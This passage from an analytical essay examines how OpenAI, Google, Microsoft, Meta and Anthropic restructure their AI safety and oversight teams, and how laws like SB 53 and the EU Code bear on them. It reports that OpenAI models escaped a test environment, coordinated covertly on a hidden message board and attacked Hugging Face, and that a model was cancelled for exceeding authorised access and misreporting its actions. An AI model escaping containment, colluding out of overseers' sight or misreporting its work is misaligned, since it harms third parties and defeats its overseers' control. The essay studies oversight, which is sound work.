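| Preparedness | Created October 2023, existence disputed since July 2026 | Measuring catastrophic risks from models | Head of safety, by August 2026 | OpenAI denies disbanding it | Senior staff for each type of risk |
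| Safety Systems | Created by October 2023, moved July 2026 | Making models safe to release | Vice-president of research and safety, since July 2026 | Safety and research now share one leader | Same teams, new boss |

Only Preparedness and Safety Systems were responsible for assessing models before release. OpenAI announced Preparedness in a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, as an addition to its existing Safety Systems team. The other three units did long-term research, gave advice or explained the company's mission. Closing them probably didn't remove any check on launches. The greater risk was that nobody else would fund their long-term work.

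The number of safety units that OpenAI has closed depends on which teams count as safety units. Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026), a blog post, called Mission Alignment the second dedicated safety team to be closed in under two years, which leaves out AGI Readiness. One could also exclude Mission Alignment, since its role was to explain OpenAI's mission rather than to check anyone's work.

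### Superalignment and its computing power

OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of its existing computing resources and aimed to solve the alignment problem within four years (Fortune, 2024). The team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and the team disbanded within days (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024).

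Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). He also said his team had been "struggling for compute". Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, concluded that OpenAI was no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously.

Resource dependence theory offers a less damning explanation. Computing power is OpenAI's main expense, and product teams can show investors what they will do with it, so the theory predicts that they will win disputes over it even if nobody has changed their mind about safety. Either way, the promise did not protect the safety team. It was also smaller than it might seem, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had at the time. If that total grew fourfold, the same amount would be only 5% of it.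 How much the team actually received is not publicly known.

Chief executive Sam Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman replied that OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work and that it was fine if this delayed releases. But by August 2024, resignations had greatly reduced the number of researchers working on AGI safety, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee. Fortune (2024) named eight who had left besides Sutskever and Leike. Other teams could take over Superalignment's tasks but could not easily replace that many specialists.

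### Projects that changed hands twice

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team disbanded when its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024. The team had worked on policies to help the company and society prepare for AGI (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). Brundage thought he could be more effective outside the company. His colleague Rosie Campbell later left and cited the end of the team as one reason, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*.

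Brundage wrote at the time that his staff would join other teams and that some projects would go to Mission Alignment. That team also closed, 16 months after OpenAI created it, according to *Someone Else Will* (2026). Its head, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist", a title that Intelligibberish's *The Guard Dog and the Fortune Teller* ridiculed. He left the company in August 2026. It is not known where Brundage's projects are now.

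OpenAI described the end of its Mission Alignment team as a routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company. This could well be true, but checking it would require knowing how often OpenAI reorganises its product teams, which is not public.

The many departures from OpenAI, including the turnover in safety leadership that Gizmodo joked about, are hard to interpret without knowing the reasons for them. For example, Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT (Tech Brew, 2026), so her departure is weak evidence about how OpenAI tests its models.

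### Safety moves under research

In July 2026, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving. Stan reports that Heidecke's work had included the tests for dangerous abilities, and that Saachi Jain took over his job on an interim basis.

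The merger mainly changes how OpenAI settles disagreements between safety and research. Glaese can move researchers or computing power to a safety problem without negotiating with another department, which could save weeks. But if the safety staff want to delay a model that the researchers want to finish, she can settle the matter herself, and more senior executives and directors may never hear about it. A head of safety who could speak to directors privately would reduce this risk. It is not known whether Jain can do so, or who sets her pay and budget.

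### What is disputed about Preparedness

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, but did not dispute that it had divided the work by subject, and the newspaper did not withdraw its report. The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for self-improving AI all reported to Jain, whom it now called head of safety. According to Constantin, nobody seems to have lost a job.

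The newspaper and OpenAI therefore disagree over whether these people still form a team. Both accounts could be accurate if the newspaper meant a unit with its own head and OpenAI meant a group of people with a shared task. In its statement, OpenAI named one head of safety and described leaders for three areas, but did not mention a head of Preparedness.

Oversight depends less on whether a team exists than on whether someone combines the findings. Suppose one group finds that a model is fairly good at breaking into computers, and another finds it fairly good at improving its own code. Neither result alone might justify a delay, but a model with both abilities could be much harder to contain. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI implied in its reply that Jain does. She could do this job well if she has the standing to object and staff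 to help her compare the results, but it is not known whether she has either.

The reported reason for the change was "streamlining" before OpenAI sold shares to the public. That could mean clarifying who is responsible for what or removing obstacles to launches, since a company preparing for a stock market listing has reason to do both.

### Who can stop a launch

Preparedness had no written veto for the change to remove. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from different departments reviews safeguards. The group can recommend approving a model, running further tests or strengthening protections. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

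Under this procedure, specialists produce the evidence, but executives decide. Splitting up the specialists leaves the formal procedure intact but could change the decisions, because executives may find it easier to reject three reports that each describe a moderate concern than one report that explains how the concerns add up.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a more direct power to stop work. A new monitoring system checks for signs that a model is misbehaving during training or testing, and alerts the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which NASA's engineers had to prove that Columbia was in danger. The rule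 applies to running experiments, however, and gives nobody the right to refuse a product launch.

### The case for integration

The best argument for putting safety inside research is that models can now do damage before release, so a team that waits for a finished model may be too late to help. Weeks before the reported split of Preparedness, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune (2026), the models had been cooperating for months through a message board that OpenAI's employees did not know about.

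James Thompson's theory of coordination supports the same conclusion, since testing throughout training requires testers and researchers to adjust constantly to each other's work. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) that gives its more capable models access to tools. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

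That cost may be harder to cut than the 20% of computing power once promised to Superalignment. Superalignment was a separate team that had to compete for its computing power, whereas OpenAI's researchers now have to pay for monitoring whenever they run a covered experiment. If they run twice as many, spending on monitoring roughly doubles. OpenAI could still relax the rule.

Reed Albergotti argued in *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (2026) that "Safety is the product", because a company that sells unreliable AI will not last long. This is persuasive for faults that customers notice, such as an AI agent using someone's accounts without permission. But a model that could help a terrorist make a weapon might work perfectly for everyone else, so OpenAI would not see the danger in its sales.

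The old arrangement was not a high standard either. Before the incident, OpenAI had monitored only the work it considered most risky. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that keeping close track of what agents do was basic practice. The reported split cannot have caused this failure, because the failure came first.

### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years at OpenAI. He had led transparency work on the safety team, including the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that OpenAI relies on trial and error, releasing products and then improving its safeguards when problems appear. He thought this approach "guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's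 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026) and that the failures grow as models become more capable.

Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working but said the company was sprinting from one launch to the next. He wanted AI developers to learn from nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

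His criticism concerns the pace of work and the company's culture more than its organisation chart. If he is right, restoring a separate Preparedness team would not be enough, because the team would face the same launch dates. His nuclear comparison gives some support to integration, because the U.S. Navy's reactor programme also keeps safety work inside engineering. But the Navy's programme protects those engineers from managers with deadlines, and OpenAI's new structure does not clearly do the same.

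Robinson wrote the safety reports himself, so he probably knew how much time OpenAI allowed for them, but he may have known less about arguments among senior executives. Other critics have focused on the loss of staff. The Obsolete Newsletter described the end of AGI Readiness as a further move away from OpenAI's original emphasis on safety.

Around the same time, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny notes no reported connection between the dismissals and Robinson's departure. The company may have been enforcing a reasonable confidentiality rule, but the dismissals could also make other staff more cautious about raising concerns. The number of people now working on safety at OpenAI is not known.

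### Launches and training runs after the change

OpenAI slowed or stopped several pieces of work in the two months after the reported split. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, had "critical" cybersecurity abilities. It expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A few days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability.

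On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it tested its safeguards on a smaller scale. In September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says Astra was the first model to receive this rating. OpenAI released Astra that month with additional safeguards.

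At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Geo News (2026), in *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests had raised doubts about whether the model would stay within its authorised limits and report its actions accurately. The cancellation was probably expensive, because OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

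OpenAI could therefore still stop an important launch shortly before its planned date. This is good evidence against the claim that the reorganisation made safety tests meaningless. It is weaker evidence that safety staff can stop a launch against executives' wishes, because the executives may have agreed with them. It is not known who first proposed the cancellation. The faults would also have annoyed customers, so a product manager unconcerned about catastrophic risk might have made the same decision.

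The number of delays also does not show that oversight has become stricter. OpenAI had also postponed a model for extra safety tests in July 2025, one it planned to let anyone download, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Models have since become more dangerous, which should lead to more delays under any structure. For example, if two of ten launches once had a serious fault, the safety staff might have delayed both. If eight of ten now have one and the staff delay four of those, delays have doubled, but the share of faulty launches they stop has fallen from 100% to 50%.

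### How the first five predictions fare

| Prediction | Result at OpenAI | Not known |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New units keep replacing old ones where nobody can measure results | Partly supported | How often product teams change |
| 2. Authority follows outside pressure and launch pressure | Mixed | How much authority each unit had |
| 3. Titles and commitments outlast the power to delay a launch | Supported for computing power only | Whether safety staff ever had this power |
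| 4. Real integration brings written duties, budget and measures, and quality holds | Partly supported | Staff budgets and the quality of tests |
| 5. Visibility falls | Supported for staff, contradicted for findings | Number of safety staff |

Consistent with the first prediction, the units whose results were hardest to measure closed, while Safety Systems, which can count some of its failures, survived under a new leader. But two of the three closures came as the unit's leader left, which fits Tolbert and Zucker's observation that some new units last only as long as the person who heads them. There are too few cases to tell which explanation is better.

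Outside pressure affected OpenAI's safety work. The company announced Preparedness just before an international summit and introduced its strictest controls after the Hugging Face attack. The timing of the reported split is harder to explain, because by then the attack had increased outside pressure and the expected share sale had increased commercial pressure. Launch pressure did not simply decide the outcome, at least that summer. OpenAI slowed its work after the reported split, while its competitor Anthropic said it saw no need to, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported.

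Superalignment is the clearest example of the third prediction, since by Leike's account the team was short of computing power while the public promise was still in effect. The prediction is harder to test for launches. OpenAI's leadership formally had the final decision both before and after July 2026, so the safety staff may have had no power to lose.

The evidence for real integration is stronger for monitoring than for the tests that Preparedness ran. Monitoring has written rules, a known cost and a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the tests, OpenAI has described leaders for each type of risk. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a chapter on who is responsible for managing risks, but it dates from May 2026, before the reorganisation. The Astra rating shows that the cybersecurity tests continued and affected how OpenAI handled the model, but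 not whether the biological tests are as thorough as before.

The fifth prediction assumed that outsiders lose sight of a named team's work when the team becomes less distinct. At OpenAI, they did lose sight of who does the work. OpenAI (2025) had listed its safety teams and their tasks, but in August 2026 the public learned who was in charge of catastrophic risks only through a disputed newspaper report. OpenAI has still published a good deal about its findings and methods, including its assessment of Astra. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to document their safety arguments before continuing a major training run. The company has also agreed to let outside assessors work inside it. Outsiders can now read more about what OpenAI's safety staff found, but they still can't tell how many people do the work or whether anyone has overruled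 them.

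## Oversight units at Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic

OpenAI has mostly kept its safety staff close to its researchers. Google has moved its oversight staff between research, compliance and public policy. Microsoft closed a team that advised product designers but kept the central office that writes its rules. Meta sent its specialists to product teams and later automated much of its risk review. Anthropic has mainly added teams.

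### Google's Ethical AI team

Google's Ethical AI team studied how AI systems can harm people or treat them unfairly. In December 2020, one of its two leaders, Timnit Gebru, left after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. According to *Google overhauls ethical AI team*, her managers took a message from her as an ultimatum and told her they had accepted her resignation, but she says she never offered to resign. Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, two months later.

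In February 2021, Google placed the team and other employees who worked on fairness under Marian Croak, an executive who had been working on site reliability and who would report to Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI (Fortune, 2021). The team gained colleagues and a senior leader, but Dean had publicly defended the company's handling of the paper, and any later dispute about a paper could end up with him.

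Dean apologised to staff for the way Google had handled Gebru's exit and announced new policies. In April, the team lost Samy Bengio, a research manager whom its members saw as a key ally, according to BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. As at other technology companies, some of the team's protection had come from an informal personal relationship.

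The Ethical AI team mainly did research, so the dispute was about its freedom to publish. A different team reviewed Google's products.

### The team that reviewed Google's products

The Responsible Innovation team checked projects against Google's AI Principles, an ethical charter from 2018. In 2022, Google moved the team into its company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) called this a "milestone moment" that would make governance more centralised. A compliance office has no product to launch, and it can often cite a law when a manager resists. But it may give less attention to harms that the law allows.

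Google's reviewers gave "launch guidance". They could approve a project, approve it with recommendations, or call for more extensive changes. Google said that most projects could launch if the product team followed the reviewers' suggestions. It did not explain who made the decision when a team refused to follow them.

The reviewers did have some influence. In 2022, Google was testing Parti and Imagen, which create images from text. Reviewers recognised that people could use them to make deepfakes or degrading pictures, and Google blocked images of people even in internal tests. Employees were disappointed, especially since competitors' models allowed such images. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces and showed that existing software could detect the photorealistic ones, so Google relaxed the ban for images without realistic faces. It still decided not to release Imagen to the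 public without further safeguards.

By the end of 2023, ChatGPT had put Google under much greater commercial pressure. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reported more than 500 reviews, over twice as many as the year before. It also described an agreement to release the technology for photorealistic images of people, with strict testing and filters. Google may have made this change because its filters had improved or because it feared falling behind, and its account does not separate the two reasons.

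Google was also merging these reviews into its general risk management system, which would support "first-line reviews" of AI. In the three lines model, the first line is the people who own the product, so this was a step towards absorption. Google said it needed the change to handle the growing number of reviews.

Google split its Responsible Innovation team in early 2024. According to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, the team's founder and leader, Jen Gennai, left the role, and 90% of the staff moved to Trust and Safety, a group within the global affairs division. Google said the work would continue, but employees were unsure how reviews would happen.

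### Five changes in six years

Google has given a reason for most of its changes. In April 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai explained two of them to employees in *Building for our AI future*.

| Year | Change | Google's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Ethical AI and other fairness staff placed under Croak | A more diplomatic debate about a divided field (Croak) |
| 2022 | Responsible Innovation moved to compliance | More centralised governance |
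| 2024 | Most of Responsible Innovation moved to Trust and Safety | Clearer accountability and more testing |
| 2024 | Responsible AI teams moved from Google Research to DeepMind | Closer to where Google builds its models |
| 2026 | DeepMind's responsibility team to move to global affairs | Closer to other responsibility teams |

The last two explanations conflict. In 2024, Google wanted responsibility staff near the people who build models, and in 2026 it planned to move such staff away from them. Both aims are reasonable, since a team can't sit close to everyone. But neither explanation mentions how well the previous arrangement had worked, as one would expect if nobody could measure it. It is unclear how many people moved both times, because DeepMind had its own responsibility staff before 2024.

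### From DeepMind to global affairs

DeepMind's responsibility team has about 90 people. They test whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and they study how chatbots affect users psychologically. In February 2026, Helen King led the team as a DeepMind vice-president, while Laurie Richardson ran Trust and Safety separately (Richardson and King, 2026, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*).

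DeepMind also had the final say on model releases. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves these releases, while other forums and central risk experts review the applications built on the models. A council of senior managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company, advises on the long-term risks of AGI. Google describes the council as making recommendations, so it probably does not hear appeals against launches.

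Google changed DeepMind's leadership in August 2026 (Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, 2026). Demis Hassabis handed daily management to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who said his main focus was delivering the plan for Gemini, Google's main family of models. Kavukcuoglu wrote that the company had to act with "absolute intention and velocity", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines in recent months. In April, Google co-founder Sergey Brin had told hundreds of employees that DeepMind needed to move faster, according to Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026).

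About three weeks after the leadership change, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google planned to move DeepMind's responsibility team. Staff told managers they would see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups staying in DeepMind, and Google refused, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). DIGITIMES reported that staff also worried about spotting cybersecurity threats in new models.

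King answered several of these concerns. She said the team would keep its access to DeepMind, its computing resources and its headcount, and that Google would continue to support publishing its research, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian summary of Quartz's reporting. Her assurances cover many of the right subjects, but headcount is a weak guarantee. The team would still have 90 people if 20 experienced testers left because they would rather work in a laboratory and Google replaced them with 20 policy analysts.

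Google planned to complete the move in early September. The reports date from August, so they do not confirm that it happened.

### Why a policy division is a different kind of boss

A head of research wants to finish a capable model on time, so the findings most at risk are those that would delay it. A head of public policy wants laws and public opinion to favour the company, so the findings most at risk there are those that a legislator, journalist or opposing lawyer could use.

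Moving oversight staff to policy threatens outsiders' access to their findings more directly than moving them under research does. Suppose the team discovers in March that long conversations with a chatbot make some teenagers lonelier, and a legislature will vote on a chatbot bill in June. A head of research might resist changing the chatbot because engineers are busy with the next model. A head of policy might be happy to change it but prefer to publish the study after the vote. The product would be safer under the head of policy, but outsiders would know less.

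It can also threaten their access, because a promise of access may cover finished models but not the informal conversations in which researchers first mention a problem.

Placing testers in a policy division has some advantages. The division's head has less reason to overlook a danger to meet a deadline. Policy staff also hear early about new laws, and ethics owners at other companies found legal requirements far more persuasive than ethical arguments. King's team might become more independent of DeepMind's managers if someone in global affairs can hold up a release. It is not known whether the team will vote in the Launch Review forum, or whether its head can object to the forum's decision.

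A legal department creates a similar problem with publication, as critics of placing compliance under the general counsel have argued.

### Microsoft kept the office that writes the rules

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, created in 2019, writes company-wide rules and reviews sensitive uses of AI. A separate team, Ethics and Society, helped designers and engineers apply the company's principles to particular products. In March 2023, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had eliminated this team during a round of 10,000 layoffs.

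Platformer reported that the team had already shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022, when most members moved elsewhere in the company. An executive told staff that senior leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. A before-and-after comparison that started in early 2023 would greatly understate how much Microsoft had reduced the team.

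The central office could take over some of Ethics and Society's work. It could write rules for recurring problems, require product teams to document their tests, and examine a few difficult cases in depth. It could also insist on changes because it had a formal role in the company's procedures.

It was less able to replace people who joined product teams while a design could still change. Former members told Platformer that product teams often did not know how the company's principles applied to their work, and that Ethics and Society showed them. The team also looked for problems that no rule yet covered. For example, it warned that an image generator could harm artists by imitating their styles, and suggested blocking the names of living artists. According to Platformer, Microsoft began testing the product in some countries without adopting the team's proposals, although the company said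 it had changed the tool in response to the concerns.

Microsoft kept its central reviewers and closed its team of advisers. On paper, at least, this is closer to the opposite of what critics of absorption usually fear, which is that a company will keep the helpful work and drop the work that can block a launch. Keeping the reviewers is probably safer than closing both groups. But reviewers depend on someone noticing a problem and bringing it to them, and the advisers had been well placed to do that.

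Microsoft later reported that its responsible AI community had grown from 350 to more than 400 people during 2023, more than half of whom worked on it full-time. This is good evidence that the company did not abandon responsible AI, but the figures don't show how many of these people helped designers as Ethics and Society had, or how many could block a release.

### Meta's dispersed teams and automated reviews

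Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. The team had about two dozen people, including engineers and ethics specialists, who advised on the possible harms of the company's products. Meta said most of them would do similar work elsewhere in the company. In November 2023, it broke up its Responsible AI team, which had worked on problems such as bias in algorithms. Most members moved to the generative AI product group, and others to AI infrastructure.

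The second change could have been sensible integration. Generative AI had become Meta's priority, and people who understand bias can do more about it while engineers are still training a model. But the former members now worked for managers who were trying to catch up with competitors. Meta has not published how much of their time still went to their old tasks.

NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A team updating a product would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an immediate decision and a list of requirements to meet before launch. Previously, human reviewers had to approve the update. Meta said people would still handle new and complex issues and that only low-risk decisions would be automated. In October 2025, it laid off staff in its risk organisation, saying automated checks had reduced the need for manual work.

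Automation can make oversight more consistent and save expert reviewers from wasting time on trivial updates, but the system may misjudge which updates are trivial. If a hypothetical company makes 1,000 changes a year, and its system clears 900 automatically but wrongly classes 1% of them as low-risk, nine risky changes a year will never reach a human reviewer. The system also relies on the product team's answers, so it may miss a danger that the team has not thought of.

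This arrangement differs from the four most common kinds of change at AI developers. The company may keep a strict rule that no product launches without approval, but software gives most of the approvals. An outsider could see the number of completed reviews rise while the number of people able to question a product falls. Checking the system would require human experts to review a random sample of the automatic approvals without first seeing its decisions.

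### Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and safety research has been a large part of its work since then. It has separate teams for alignment research, for studying how models work internally, and for preventing misuse. Many members of these teams work alongside the people who train its models, so its structure is more like OpenAI's current one than like that of a bank with an independent risk department.

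Anthropic gives formal responsibility for its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links more dangerous model abilities to stricter safeguards, to an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the post from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, in October 2024. Under the version of the policy adopted that month, the chief executive and the officer decide together whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release, and they inform the board. Employees can report possible violations anonymously.

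Anthropic had a named officer with a written role in the decision, which many developers at the time did not. But Kaplan also helps lead the research that produces the models. If he and the chief executive both want to release a model, the procedure gives lower-ranking safety employees no veto. Anthropic has since given some outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees, which could help the board hear about disagreements.

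Anthropic is not known to have closed a safety unit, but it has reorganised some of its teams. In March 2026, it created the Anthropic Institute under Jack Clark, a co-founder who had led its policy work. The institute combined the Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, with two groups that study AI's effects on society and the economy.

Anthropic therefore also has people who test for dangerous abilities working for an executive with a background in public policy. The bias this creates could go in either direction. Anthropic has argued for laws on advanced AI, so an alarming test result may support its position, and outsiders might need to worry about exaggeration. The same result could be inconvenient for a company that opposes such laws, which might keep it quiet. Publishing the test methods would help in both cases, because others could repeat the tests.

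### How the predictions fare at the four companies

| Prediction | Google | Microsoft | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New units keep replacing old ones where nobody can measure results | Partly supported | Mixed: one unit closed, the central office lasted | Weak: units closed without clear successors | No closures to test it |
| 2. Authority follows outside and launch pressure | Timing fits | Timing fits | Timing fits | Not known |
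| 3. Titles and commitments outlast the power to delay a launch | Not known | Principles outlasted the advisers, but reviewers remained | Not known | Not known |
| 4. Real integration brings duties, budget and measures, and quality holds | Promises of access and staff, no results yet | Written rules, quality not known | Written requirements, quality not known | Written duties, quality not known |
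| 5. Visibility falls | Mixed | Mixed: team disappeared, total staff published | Supported for staff | No clear fall |

Launch pressure is the factor that fits these cases most consistently. Microsoft closed Ethics and Society while it was hurrying to sell OpenAI's models, Meta sent specialists to its generative AI group during the same race, and Google announced the plan for King's team soon after several missed deadlines. But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because AI companies have been under launch pressure almost continuously since the end of 2022, and nearly any reorganisation in that period will seem to fit. A better test would compare what the units could refuse before and after the pressure rose, but none of the companies has published that information.

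The first prediction fits Google better than Microsoft. Google's repeated changes look like perpetual reform, but Microsoft's central office has existed since 2019, although its effect on harm is just as hard to measure. One possible reason is that the office produces rules and approvals that other people need, while an advisory team has to persuade product teams to consult it.

Google is a partial exception to the fifth prediction. It published the number of AI Principles reviews in 2023, after it moved the team, and in 2026 it reported that its specialist testers had completed more than 350 exercises the previous year. But these figures count different activities, so outsiders can't tell from them whether oversight grew or shrank.

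### How often do other teams change?

Large technology companies reorganise often, and it is not clear that they treat safety staff differently from other staff. In the reorganisation announced in Pichai's 2024 memo, Google moved responsibility teams, but it also combined the teams for Android, Chrome and hardware, and moved more of its model-building research into DeepMind. The year before, Google had merged two AI laboratories and put its search teams under one leader. The August 2026 changes also affected DeepMind as a whole.

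If an ordinary team has a 30% chance of a major change each year, a company with four safety units that change at the same rate should expect six changes in five years (4 × 5 × 0.3). Google's five changes between 2021 and 2026 may be normal or even low for a company its size. Nobody outside Google knows the rate for its other teams, or exactly how many responsibility teams it has had.

News coverage makes the problem worse. Suppose technology companies have 50 safety units and 1,000 product teams, and within a few years they close 20% of each, or ten safety units and 200 product teams. If journalists report eight of the safety closures but only four of the product closures, readers will see twice as many stories about safety units, even though both kinds of team were equally likely to close. Journalists will write almost nothing about the 40 safety units that survived.

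No published study appears to show that companies reorganise safety units more often than other teams. The cases at Google, Microsoft and Meta show that such changes happen, and sometimes what was lost as a result, but they can't show that the changes are unusual. Anthropic's apparent stability can't show that its structure is better, because a fast-growing company has less reason to close any team.

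Personnel records from several developers could settle the question. Researchers would need each team's start date, size, changes of manager or department, and any closing date. They could then compare safety units with other teams of similar size and age at the same company. They would need to include units that still exist, because a study of closures alone would repeat the journalists' bias.

Comparing safety units with basic research and security review teams can also help explain why safety units change. Basic research rarely blocks a launch, but its results are hard to measure, while security reviews can block a launch and have more measurable results. If safety units change about as often as basic research teams, the difficulty of measuring their results is a good explanation. If they change about as often as security review teams, and both change more often than basic research teams,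 resistance from product managers is more likely.

Without access to personnel records, researchers could reconstruct part of this history from employees' online profiles, job advertisements, and the affiliations on published papers. These sources would miss many product teams, whose staff seldom publish, and people often update their profiles months late. The sources would also omit changes in authority. A complete dataset would record who could delay a launch before and after each move, because a safety unit and a product team could change departments equally often while only the safety unit lost its power over releases.

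## Laws, published frameworks and outside assessors

OpenAI, Google and Meta rearranged their safety units largely as they liked. The sixth prediction is that oversight functions survive better when they are tied to laws or to reports for outsiders, and lawmakers have recently begun to create such ties for AI developers. How well these protect a safety unit depends largely on exactly what the rules require a company to keep, because a company can usually obey a vague rule in several ways.

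### How employers came to define discrimination law

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied what American employers did after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work. According to the summary of her 1992 article in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, the act never clearly defined discrimination, so organisations had to work out its meaning and measure their own compliance. Edelman argued that a law gives companies this much discretion if it is ambiguous, regulates procedures more than results, and is weakly enforced.

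Employers responded by setting up visible structures, such as equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Edelman tracked their spread in a survey of 346 organisations. A new office could help employees, but a company could also open one and go on hiring as before. Once most large employers had an office, having one came to look like what the law required.

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. It distinguished three ways a judge might treat an employer's policy, such as one against harassment. The judge might only mention the policy, might treat it as relevant to whether the employer had discriminated, or might defer to it, inferring compliance from its existence without asking whether it worked. Deference became more common over the period. Judges were more likely to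 defer when the employee had little clout, or when they had to rule on something about the employer that nobody could observe directly.

Edelman and colleagues call this process legal endogeneity, because the law gets its meaning partly from the organisations it regulates. Written opinions leave out the many disputes that settle, and some of the increase might be due to employers improving their procedures. A follow-up by Krieger, Best and Edelman used the same data, so it is not an independent check.

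Deferring to a structure is sometimes justified. A judge who knew Kalev and colleagues' results could reasonably give an employer some credit for having a diversity committee, but very little for giving its managers diversity training.

This could easily happen again in AI safety. Nobody can directly observe that a model's risk of catastrophe is low, so a judge or regulator may instead check whether the developer has a safety officer and a long published framework.

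### What the new rules require inside a company

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to CalMatters' summary of the bill. The framework has to cover internal governance, but the law does not define good governance. A company could describe a powerful safety department, a committee that meets twice a year, or a set of product teams that check their own work.

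The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is much more specific. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives developers a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter has a commitment on who is responsible for what.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Named role | None | Responsibilities at each level, from the board to operational teams |
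| Resources | None specified | Suitable staff, money, information and computing power |
| Independence | None specified | Expected of the executive who monitors risk |
| Disclosing a reorganisation | Only if it materially changes the published framework | The regulator gets the updated framework, the public at most a summary |

The Code divides responsibility for risk into oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance, which closely follows the three lines model. A company is presumed to meet the commitment if, among other things, it makes at least one executive responsible for monitoring risk and that executive does not also run research or product development. Companies may instead show that another arrangement works equally well.

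OpenAI signed the Code but may not meet the standard arrangement. It does not if Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, is also the executive who monitors risk under the Code. It is not known whether OpenAI has given that role to someone else.

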